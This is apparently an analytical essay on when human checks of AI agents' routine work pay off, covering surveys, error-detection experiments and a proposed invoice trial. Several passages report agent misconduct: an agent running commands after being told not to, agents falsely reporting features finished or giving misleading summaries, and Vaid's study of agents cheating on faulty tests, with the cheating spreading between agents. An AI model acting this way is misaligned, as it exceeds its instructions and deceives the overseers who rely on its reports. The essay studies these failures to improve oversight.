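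Some disagreements come from differences in agents and tasks rather than in standards. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building a social app for live music with a coding agent that kept declaring features finished. Each time, Meiklejohn clicked through the app and found a part that didn't work. Jozefiak, by contrast, reported that Claude Fable 5's output rarely needed fixing. Both reports can be accurate, since the two people gave different agents different work.

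### Why reports of failures give no error rate

To calculate an error rate, a company needs the number of failures and the number of runs. Public reports cover only some of the failures and don't give the number of runs. Suppose newspapers and incident databases record ten cases in a year of an agent deleting a database. If agents did ten million comparable jobs that year, the recorded rate is one in a million, and if they did 100,000, it is one in 10,000. If owners make only one deletion in 20 public, the actual rate is 20 times higher in both cases.

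Crane's post lists several other cases in which Cursor's agent did damage, including one where a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. Crane concludes that these cases form a clear pattern. The list shows that such failures have happened more than once and that telling the agent to stop doesn't always work, but it gives no way to estimate whether they happen in one session in 1,000 or one in ten million.

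Public reports also overrepresent dramatic failures and leave out most silent errors. A founder whose customers can't open for business on Saturday has good reason to write about it, while a clerk who finds a wrong postcode just corrects it. Mistakes that nobody finds go unreported. The 2026 incidents in which models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests are even weaker evidence about routine office tasks, because the testers had given those models hacking tasks.

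Incident reports are more useful for showing which safeguards were missing than for estimating how often agents fail. A company can search its own files for access tokens with broad permissions without knowing how often agents misuse them.

### VentureBeat's fall from 75 to 56 per cent

Surveys have a known total, the number of people who answered, but they usually measure what people allow or fear rather than how often agents fail.

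*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. In August 2026, 56 per cent of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said that their company allowed certain changes to live systems on the basis of automatic tests, without human review, or was preparing to do so within a year, down from 75 per cent in July.

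The word "trusting" in the headline is stronger than the wording of the survey question. Only 32 per cent already allowed such changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The other 24 per cent were working towards allowing them. A company could be among the 32 per cent if it lets an agent publish small corrections to its help pages but has a person approve everything else.

VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, of whom 16 per cent worked at companies without autonomous agents, so the 56 per cent refers to about 118 people. Renascence, which summarised the July survey in a news briefing, gives the number of respondents then as 108. If all of them had agents, the standard error of the difference is

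√(0.75 × 0.25 / 108 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 118) ≈ 0.062

The drop of 19 percentage points is about three times as large, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 31 points. The interval is hardly wider if only 90 of the July respondents had agents. The drop is therefore larger than chance alone would normally produce in two random samples. The share of respondents who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future also rose, from 20 to 42 per cent.

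But VentureBeat didn't draw random samples. Different people answered in July and August, and both groups were readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the figure also fell among those people, from 88 to 61 per cent. The share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent in the same month, probably because different kinds of company answered, since so many companies are unlikely to have adopted the same tools that quickly.

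The July figure may also have been unusually high. In June, about two-thirds of the 157 companies VentureBeat surveyed already allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them, according to a summary in Machine Learning Times. If that figure also leaves out companies without agents, the drop from June to August is about 11 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. After the July survey, Renascence reported that companies were hurrying to remove people from these decisions, but the August survey in the same series seemed to show companies becoming more cautious. A third explanation is that opinion changed little and the samples varied.

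Among respondents to the August survey whose companies test agents before release, 61 per cent said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. This is a good reason not to rely on such tests alone. The 61 per cent is not a failure rate, because a company with one failure among 500 releases counts the same as a company whose only release failed.

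Survey answers also depend heavily on what the question covers. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, only 6 per cent of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes alone, as Fortune (2025) reports. Another 43 per cent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and computing services, sponsored the survey. A company that doesn't fully trust agents with its core processes could still let one change phone numbers unsupervised, so the 6 per cent figure doesn't contradict VentureBeat's much higher ones.

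### What 80,000 Claude users worry about

The largest of these studies is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in 2026. During one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. It asked what they hoped AI would do for them, and then whether AI could develop in ways that would go against that hope or their values. Other Claude programs sorted the answers into categories. Unreliability was the most frequent concern, at 26.7 per cent, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3 per cent and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9 per cent. The unreliability category includes invented facts and sources, as well as complaints that checking takes so long it defeats the purpose of using AI.

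People named 2.3 concerns on average, so unreliability was not necessarily their main worry. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall. The ranking also depends on who answers and how the question is asked. When Anthropic gave Americans a list of 20 possible harms, job loss came first, with 64 per cent worried about it.

Anthropic found that 37 per cent of participants described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions in the interviews, and 29 per cent had seen it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had seen it, though lawyers were also the most likely to report that AI had helped them make better decisions. The participants had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, so their complaints don't come only from people who dislike AI. But the 29 per cent would include both a user who had come across one invented court case in a year of daily use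 and one who had to correct every second answer.

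## Experiments on how well people check routine work

The invoice examples assumed that a checker finds 80 per cent of the wrong entries. If the checker finds only 10 per cent, the firm that loses $500 on a wrong invoice should pay $1 for a check only when the error rate is above 2 per cent, rather than 0.25 per cent. A weak check also gives false assurance, because people have less reason to look again at a record they think somebody has checked. Experiments on clerical work suggest that a detection rate of 10 per cent is realistic for some kinds of checking.

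### Checking by eye and typing everything twice

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned each of 195 undergraduates to one of three methods of typing 30 data sheets into a computer. Some typed everything once. Others typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper. The rest typed everything twice, and the computer marked any values that differed.

Checking by eye barely helped. Students who typed the data once left an average of about 12 errors in some 1,260 values, and students who also checked by eye left about 11, a difference that could be due to chance. If both groups typed equally well, the checkers found fewer than one error in ten. Students who typed everything twice averaged less than half an error. Because of the remaining errors, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for a standard statistic that researchers use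 to judge a questionnaire.

Checking by eye added about a quarter to the typing time, while typing everything a second time added about 60 per cent. But if the first typing took an hour, checking by eye took about 17 extra minutes for each error it removed, compared with about three for typing twice.

These students were beginners checking their own typing. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, came closer to the clerk's situation by having 412 undergraduates look for errors the researchers had deliberately made. Retyping the data was much more accurate than checking it by eye or reading it aloud. Students who retyped the data but still left errors had made the two versions match each other instead of the original sheet, and some had added new errors in the process.

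A company could check an agent's 200 address changes in the same way. The clerk would read each email and type the new address without seeing the agent's version, and a program would compare the two. This should expose most of the silent errors, but the agent would save no work because the clerk would redo the whole job. The method makes more sense for checking a sample of 20 to learn how good the agent is. The clerk should settle each mismatch by rereading the email, to avoid repeating the students' mistake.

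### How often people get routine entries wrong

An agent can make some errors and still be as good as the person it replaces. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from medical research papers published between 1978 and 2008. People who typed data in once got 0.29 per cent of the fields wrong; with double entry, the rate was 0.14 per cent. People who had to find the data in medical records got 6.57 per cent wrong. The rates varied widely between databases, and the method of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

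Working from the clerk's emails is probably harder than typing from a form and easier than searching a medical record. A person would get fewer than one of 200 changes wrong at the error rate for typing, and about 13 wrong at the rate for medical records. An agent that gets two wrong could therefore be worse than the clerk or much better, depending on how messy the emails are.

Error rates are also lower when measured per field than per document. If an invoice has ten fields and a person gets each one wrong 0.29 per cent of the time, about 2.9 per cent of the invoices will contain an error. A firm that accepts this from an employee but checks every invoice from an agent that gets 1 per cent of invoices wrong is holding the agent to a stricter standard. That can be justified if the agent's errors cost more, for instance if the employee mostly mistypes reference numbers and the agent sometimes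 pays the wrong supplier.

Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4 to 30 per cent, taken from other fields, for people who inspect other people's work. If most of these errors are missed defects, inspectors find roughly 70 to 84 per cent of defects. The 80 per cent in the invoice examples is therefore plausible for an inspector but much too high for somebody who glances down a list, as Barchard and Pace's students may have done.

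### When the checker has already seen the model's answer

Someone who checks an agent's work usually sees its answer first. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. It also encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 freelancers in Britain. Each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, were told that such answers were usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. A random half also got GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up.

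The participants each did about 16 hours of research. They then answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly without GPT-4's suggestions and 73 per cent with them, which is no real difference. GPT-4 itself was right on 75 per cent, so they would have scored slightly better by accepting all of its answers.

They may still have rejected some answers. If they rejected a third of the wrong answers, they must also have rejected about 12 per cent of the right ones to end up at 74 per cent. We can't tell from the final score how many they rejected, but we can tell that they spoiled at least as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones.

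The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a sign that it was right. One wrote that there was no choice but to lean towards the AI's answer, since it was right more often than not. Deferring to the model is a sensible way to answer a question one doesn't understand, but it is useless as a check because it approves the errors the check is supposed to find.

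The questions were far harder than the clerk's emails, and GPT-4 is an old model. Recchia and colleagues say that the bias may be weaker where checking is easier, and the clerk has the email at hand and needs no legal training to read it. But the clerk can still make the same mistake. If the agent has copied an old address from the signature of a forwarded message, a clerk who searches the email for the address the agent proposed will find it there and approve the change. To catch the error, the clerk has to work out which address the customer wants, which is easier before seeing the agent's answer.

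The human checkers in Zhou and colleagues' study also often missed wrong answers to difficult questions, so we can't rely on people to catch a model's errors where it is weakest.

A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, suggests when human checking helps. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the system at the task, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear average loss, and few office tasks resemble the decisions in such experiments. Still, a company should find out whether its clerk is better than the agent at reading these emails before it assumes that the clerk's corrections will help.

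### Why people miss rare errors

A checker who finds a mistake in one record out of ten has reason to look closely at the next, but one who finds a mistake in only one out of 500 learns that looking closely is nearly always a waste of time. The second checker also forgets what mistakes look like and begins to treat slightly odd records as probably fine, because odd records nearly always have been. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Some of it is rational, since by Lijo's calculation a checker should spend less time on each draft when errors are rare.

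A better model can therefore lower the detection rate. The invented figures below illustrate how this could affect a batch of 200 customer records.

| Agent | Wrong records | Detection rate | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Better | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Much better | 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The better agent makes half as many mistakes as the old one, but more mistakes reach customers because the clerk checks less carefully. The much better agent makes only two mistakes, so even if the clerk misses both, fewer reach customers than with the old agent and a careful clerk. The danger is greatest when a model has improved enough for people to trust it but still makes a fair number of mistakes.

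If the detection rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the $500 firm's break-even error rate also doubles, to 0.5 per cent. Suppose its agent gets 0.4 per cent of invoices wrong. A manager who still uses the old detection rate will think that each $1 check saves $1.60, when it saves only 80 cents. The firm could stop checking or find a better way to check.

Experiments with planted errors can easily overestimate how well people check, because these experiments tend to contain many errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which machine-learning researchers had an hour to review an agent-written paper containing 36 planted errors. Some reviewers also had an interface for auditing the agent's work. The experimenters had left out errors that were too obvious, which makes the test more realistic. But somebody who has been asked to look for errors, and soon finds a few, will stay alert,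 while a clerk checking 200 records of which two are wrong may not.

About one in 100 of the values that Barchard and Pace's students checked was wrong. Errors were therefore as rare as with the much better agent in the table, and the students caught an even smaller share of them. But the experiment didn't vary the error rate, so it can't show whether the rarity of errors caused the low detection rate.

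### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge, in 1983, called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases where the machine needs help. An operator who only watches also loses track of what is going on and has to work it out before stepping in.

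They add that agents make this harder because the person has to follow a plan with many steps, judge each request for approval and foresee its consequences, all while doing their own work. Agents can also give misleading accounts of what they did, so someone who reads the agent's summary instead of the record of its actions may approve work that the agent never completed.

If developers treat users' approval as a sign of good work when training a model, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly will reward the model for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later models would then be harder to check, and their users would approve even more. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility but don't show that it has happened.

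The evidence for the argument is uneven. The claims about fading skills and lost awareness rest largely on older research into automation. Studies with language models support some of the links:

- People have taken a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer is accurate.
- Experienced programmers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.
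- People who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between parts of the brain, according to early evidence.

None of these studies shows that people who oversee agents for months catch fewer errors than they did at the start. The essay study is about writing, and the other two describe shortcuts that people may have taken from their first day. The 400 code reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed became more lenient, but the agents may have improved in the meantime. To show a decline, a study would have to test the same people on equally difficult errors at the start and again months later.

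Critics could also say that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. This reply is stronger for complicated work than for simple tasks, because comparing a phone number with an email takes hardly any skill that a clerk could lose. But a clerk who used to handle every email also knew which customers shared a name and which office was about to move. A clerk who only clicks "approve" will gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a plausible wrong address.

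Besides breaks, rotation and practice without AI, Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that a company could apply to routine work:

- The checker records a decision before seeing the agent's.
- Software checks whatever needs no judgement, so that people can save their attention for the rest.
- The person who checks the work isn't someone who gains from approving it, and the company doesn't reward checkers for speed.
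- The company watches for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- A second person reviews the most consequential actions.

For clerical work, the evidence best supports having clerks decide before they see the agent's answer, since this resembles typing everything twice. It is also the most expensive method. Planting known errors is cheaper and lets a company measure its own detection rate. It might also keep people alert by making errors more common. If 200 records contained two real errors, planting ten more would give the clerk 12 to find. If this raised the detection rate from 40 to 70 per cent, the clerk would miss an average of 0.6 real errors instead of 1.2. Somebody has to remove the planted errors that the clerk misses, or they will stay in the records.

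Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring checkers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of checking well. For example, a clerk who knows that the company is timing reviews can leave each record open for a minute without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on which of the remedies work.

### What checking costs

Checking also takes time, and people are bad at estimating how much. The best-known evidence comes from a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. The researchers randomly decided, task by task, whether the programmer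 could use AI. Most programmers who used AI worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. The size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, but what the programmers believed was far from what happened. A company that asks its clerk how much time the agent saves, once checking time is counted, could get an equally wrong answer.

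Checking accounted for part of the extra time. Screen recordings show that the programmers spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, or about 11 minutes on a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. They also spent time writing instructions and waiting. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, so much of the reviewing led to nothing they could use. These programmers knew their code very well, which made them fast without AI and good at seeing what was wrong with its work. They also had to meet strict standards.

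The 19 per cent figure comes from a trial of older tools, so it should not be cited as the effect of current models. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened the tasks by 18 per cent for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

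METR thinks even these estimates are probably too low, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and some programmers couldn't say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent was busy. METR concludes that AI probably saves programmers more time than it did in early 2025, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much.

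Some of this may also have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed important or daunting, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The first result is therefore best read as a finding about early-2025 tools, skilled programmers and the tasks they were willing to submit.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so participants can't choose their own. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight. This shows how quickly the tools are improving, but it is little evidence of how well people check the work, because anyone can measure how fast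 a program runs.

None of these trials varied how carefully people checked, so they can't separate the effect of checking from the other effects of using AI. Company records give a better idea of what happens to reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI programming tools at different times. Programmers produced more code with agents, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The firms' output therefore grew less than their programmers' productivity. In such a firm, each hour spent reviewing one change delays all the others waiting for review, so a check costs the firm more than the reviewer's wage.

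## How to design a study that would settle the dispute

A study could settle the factual part of the dispute for one kind of task by comparing what the same work costs with and without a check. Invoice entry is a good candidate because it is routine, large firms do a lot of it, and the supplier's document usually shows the correct entry. The result would apply only to invoices and to the agent in the study, so a dispute about customer emails would need another study.

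Take a firm that loses $500 on an uncaught error and pays $1 for a check. It could run the trial like this:

1. The firm draws invoices at random from those that arrive, including bad scans and unfamiliar layouts. If staff chose them, they might leave out the awkward ones, as some of METR's programmers held back tasks.
2. Before the agent starts, the firm writes down what counts as an error and what each kind costs. Otherwise a supporter of delegation can later dismiss a wrong cost code as a matter of taste, and a sceptic can count a missing comma.
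3. A computer assigns each invoice at random to no check, a sample audit or a full check.
4. The firm plants known errors among the invoices that people check, to measure the detection rate.
5. Afterwards, two people enter every invoice from all three groups again without seeing the agent's version.
6. The firm adds up the cost of each group: the agent, the checkers' wages, repairs and losses, including losses from errors that come to light months later.

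Invoices must be assigned at random because clerks normally check the ones that look odd, which makes checked work look worse than unchecked work. The person doing the full check should also have a full day's load of invoices, because someone who checks a third of the usual number will be fresher and the trial would overstate the detection rate.

The fifth step is expensive, but without it the unchecked group would seem to have few errors only because nobody had looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the side effects of treatments, recommends asking, whenever a study reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how many patients they followed for how long. In the trial, a third person settles every invoice on which the entries differ, without knowing which entry came from the agent. The firm corrects any error this reveals and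 charges the group the cost fixed in advance, so no supplier goes unpaid for the sake of the study. If both people and the agent make the same mistake, it stays hidden until a supplier complains.

The two people's entries also show how often people get the same invoices wrong. Drug studies include a comparison group for a similar reason. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients developed liver problems, the risk would be below 2.4 in 1,000. But a few patients were expected to develop liver problems even without the drug, so the study also included patients who had not taken it.

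### How many invoices the study needs

If an agent gets a share p of invoices wrong and its errors are independent, it completes n invoices without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n trials produce no errors, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate p is about 3/n. This follows from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. By this rule, 300 invoices processed without an error support a claim of "under 1 per cent", and 3,000 support "under 0.1 per cent". Princeton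 University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) suggests 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliability for unattended agents in critical fields. Showing that would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without an error.

The $500 firm should stop checking if the agent's error rate is below 0.25 per cent. Showing that the rate is this low takes 1,200 invoices processed without an error. An agent that gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong, which is below the threshold, would pass this test only 30 per cent of the time. A larger sample can allow for some errors. With 6,500 invoices, the upper bound on the error rate stays below 0.25 per cent if there are no more than nine errors, and the same agent would pass 88 per cent of the time.

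A sample of that size is also about right for comparing costs. With this agent and a checker who finds 80 per cent of errors, the expected cost per invoice is 50 cents without a check and $1.10 with one. A single $500 loss can shift the average of a small group, so the firm needs roughly 6,500 invoices in each group, or nearly 20,000 across all three, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 60-cent difference.

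With about 100 planted errors, the firm could measure the detection rate to within ten percentage points. But in a group of 6,500 invoices, the planted errors would outnumber the real ones by about 15 to one, which would probably keep the clerk more alert than usual. If the firm planted only one error per 500 invoices, it would need 50,000 checked invoices to measure the rate equally well.

A manager can also misuse the upper bound by treating it as the likely error rate. After 300 clean invoices the bound is 1 per cent, which under the break-even rule would mean that each $1 check saves $4. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to make decisions can backfire, and recommends combining the new data with what people already know. Suppose a firm's best guess from earlier tests is one error in 1,000 invoices, and it gives that guess as much weight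 as data from 1,000 invoices. After another 300 clean ones, its best estimate is about one in 1,300, and a $1 check saves 31 cents. But people who disagree about supervision will start from different guesses, so a study meant to persuade both sides has to be large enough to outweigh those guesses.

### When one cause produces many errors

Errors are often not independent. If a large supplier moves the total to a different corner of its invoice, an agent may misread every invoice from that supplier on the same morning. Statisticians describe this with the within-batch correlation ρ, which is 0 if two invoices from the same batch are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if a batch is always entirely right or entirely wrong. For n invoices in batches of m, the effective sample size is

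n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 3,000 invoices in batches of 100 with ρ = 0.1, this gives an effective sample size of 3,000 / 10.9, or about 275. Finding no errors in the 3,000 invoices would then support only an error rate under 1.1 per cent, rather than under 0.1 per cent.

To see why the loss is so large, suppose that most batches contain no errors, but in a few bad batches one invoice in ten is wrong. The firm has seen only 30 batches, so by the rule of three, up to about a tenth of all batches could be bad. That means up to about 1 per cent of all invoices could be wrong. The formula is an approximation, and the bound can be lower if errors cluster in other ways.

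The firm can recover most of the loss by checking fewer invoices from each of more batches. Ten invoices from each of 300 batches also make 3,000, but the effective sample is about 1,580 and the bound is 0.19 per cent, which is low enough for the $500 firm. The firm would have to estimate ρ from errors in earlier work, because a sample without errors contains no information about how errors cluster.

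Agents that work together may also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which worked on programming problems where one of the tests was faulty. An agent could fail the faulty test, report it, or cheat by writing code to get past it, against its instructions. When agents could see only honest work by teammates, 4 per cent cheated, but 94 per cent did when they saw a cheat that the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

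Cheating spread between agents even though an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 went on to cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but hardly at all when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results don't give a value of ρ for invoices. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Still, the experiments show that agents' errors can be strongly correlated when the agents see one another's work. An invoice agent might see that its teammates leave a difficult field blank and that the system accepts this. The trial should therefore let agents share records only if they will do so in normal use, and count all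 agents with a shared record as one batch. Each of the three groups also needs its own record, because shortcuts from the unchecked group could otherwise spread to the others.

### What factories, driverless cars and banks can contribute

Manufacturers use acceptance sampling to decide from a sample whether to accept a whole delivery. The buyer tests some of the parts and accepts the delivery if the number of defects is no higher than a limit fixed in advance. The buyer and seller can calculate how often this rule will reject a good delivery or accept a bad one, and agree on both risks before anyone inspects the parts.

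A variant from the 1940s suits work that arrives continuously, and the sample audit group could use it. The clerk checks every invoice until 500 in a row are correct, then checks a random one in ten, and goes back to checking every invoice as soon as an error turns up. In the long run, the clerk checks about 15 per cent of invoices if one in 1,000 is wrong, and about 94 per cent if one in 100 is wrong. The amount of checking adjusts to the error rate even if nobody knows that rate. These figures assume that the clerk finds every error in the invoices checked, which is less realistic than assuming that a factory worker measuring bolts finds every faulty one.

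Self-driving cars illustrate the limits of testing when the worst failures are rare. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. An invoice study would need about 38,000 invoices to estimate an error rate of 0.25 per cent with the same precision. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone couldn't prove that driverless cars were safe, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. They calculated that a few million miles would be enough to test for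 injuries and crashes only if none occurred, and they expected that some would.

Companies released driverless cars without that proof and collected the evidence on the road. Waymo (2026) reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about three instead of 50 over more than 220 million miles. In Atlanta, Waymo had no such crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the distance Waymo drove there, and at that rate they would have had none about 30 per cent of the time. Crashes with any injury were common enough in Atlanta to show a clear difference.

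Researchers also had to count the same kinds of crashes for people and automated cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving automated cars were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The institute couldn't calculate a rate for the other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

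The invoice trial is too small to measure the rate of rare disasters, just as the driving tests are too small to measure the rate of deaths. If the agent pays no wrong accounts in 6,500 invoices, the true rate of wrong payments could still be as high as about one in 2,200. At $50,000 per wrong payment, the average loss could be $23 per invoice, far more than a check costs. So even after a good result, the firm should have software compare account numbers with its supplier list and have a person confirm any changes.

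*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank's test result should apply to only one deployment, meaning a particular model with its tools, permissions and controls. The bank states how independently the agent works, in which field, which actions it may take and what safeguards contain it. In the paper's two worked examples, a result stays valid for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first.

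The scheme also requires a bank to demonstrate that human approval is a real check. If the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as working more independently than its settings suggest. To measure what reviewers catch, the bank plants wrong proposals, which software blocks before they take effect. Hsu and colleagues haven't yet tested the scheme on real deployments. They leave open how often a bank should repeat a test, and whether reviewers' performance on planted errors predicts how they will handle unusual real cases. The trial could help answer both questions.

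### Obstacles

**Model updates.** A firm with 100,000 invoices a year would need about ten weeks to collect 20,000, and then some months for late complaints to arrive. By then the provider may have replaced the model. All three providers in Princeton's reliability study released new models between its first and final versions. If the provider allows it, the firm can keep one version for the whole trial. Afterwards it can run each new version on the same invoices overnight and compare the results with the correct entries, which it now knows. This updates the error rate but not the detection rate, because a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

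New suppliers and layouts gradually make the stored invoices less representative, so the firm has to keep auditing some live ones. Suppose the error rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent and the clerk finds 80 per cent of the errors in audited invoices. The agent will make about 125 errors on average before the clerk finds the first if the firm audits one invoice in 100, and about 12 if it audits one in ten.

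Firms won't publish their invoices, and a firm with embarrassing results may not publish anything. Firms could register the trial before it starts and release only the number of invoices processed, errors of each type, planted errors found and hours spent checking. In the banking proposal, an independent assessor can work on site so that the records never leave the bank.

Having two people enter nearly 20,000 invoices by hand to find silent errors costs about $156,000, at $4 per entry. If the agent gets one in 1,000 invoices wrong, a firm with 100,000 invoices a year saves $60,000 a year by dropping the full check, so it would take more than two and a half years to recover the cost of the study. Ten firms could share the cost, as long as they use the same agent in the same setup and report their results both separately and together.

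A second AI model could also enter the invoices, so that people need to enter only those on which the two models disagree and a random tenth of the rest. This is much cheaper but gives weaker evidence. If the models agree on 6,000 invoices and people find no errors in a random 600 of them, the error rate among the 6,000 could still be 0.5 per cent, twice the break-even rate.

### Results that would count against each position

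Two additions would let the trial test more of the competing claims. The agent could enter a few hundred of the invoices several times, including versions with the layout or wording changed. The firm could also plant errors at different rates for different clerks and keep the same clerks for six months. Everyone should agree on the limits before the trial begins.

| Position | Result that would count against it |
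|---|---|
| OpenAI: users can delegate routine work and decide only the consequential cases | Among invoices that the agent didn't refer to a person, no check costs more than a full check |
| Mollick: simple errors are no longer the main problem | Most of the losses come from misread or wrongly copied entries |
| Princeton group: accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an agent can work unattended | Agents with similar accuracy also fail in similar ways and cause similar losses when nobody checks |
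| Epoch AI: a task is ready for automation only when a model meets the whole employee standard | The agent falls short of the standard, but using it without a check still costs least |
| Mitchell and colleagues: overseeing agents makes people worse at it | Clerks find as many equally difficult planted errors after six months as in the first week |
| Passi and Singh: an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to supervise than a bad one | Clerks find the same share of planted errors whether these are rare or common |

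For the last two rows, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With 100 planted errors at the start and 100 six months later, the margin of error on the change is about 11 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a fall from 80 to 70 per cent in the share caught. Passi and Singh's broader claim that oversight will always be necessary is easier to challenge, because one routine task that is cheapest without a human check, even after counting rare, expensive errors, would be a counterexample.

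Firms that lose different amounts from an error could still reach opposite conclusions from the same error rate. The study should therefore publish error counts, detection rates and checking times separately from total costs, so that other firms can calculate costs with their own losses and wages.
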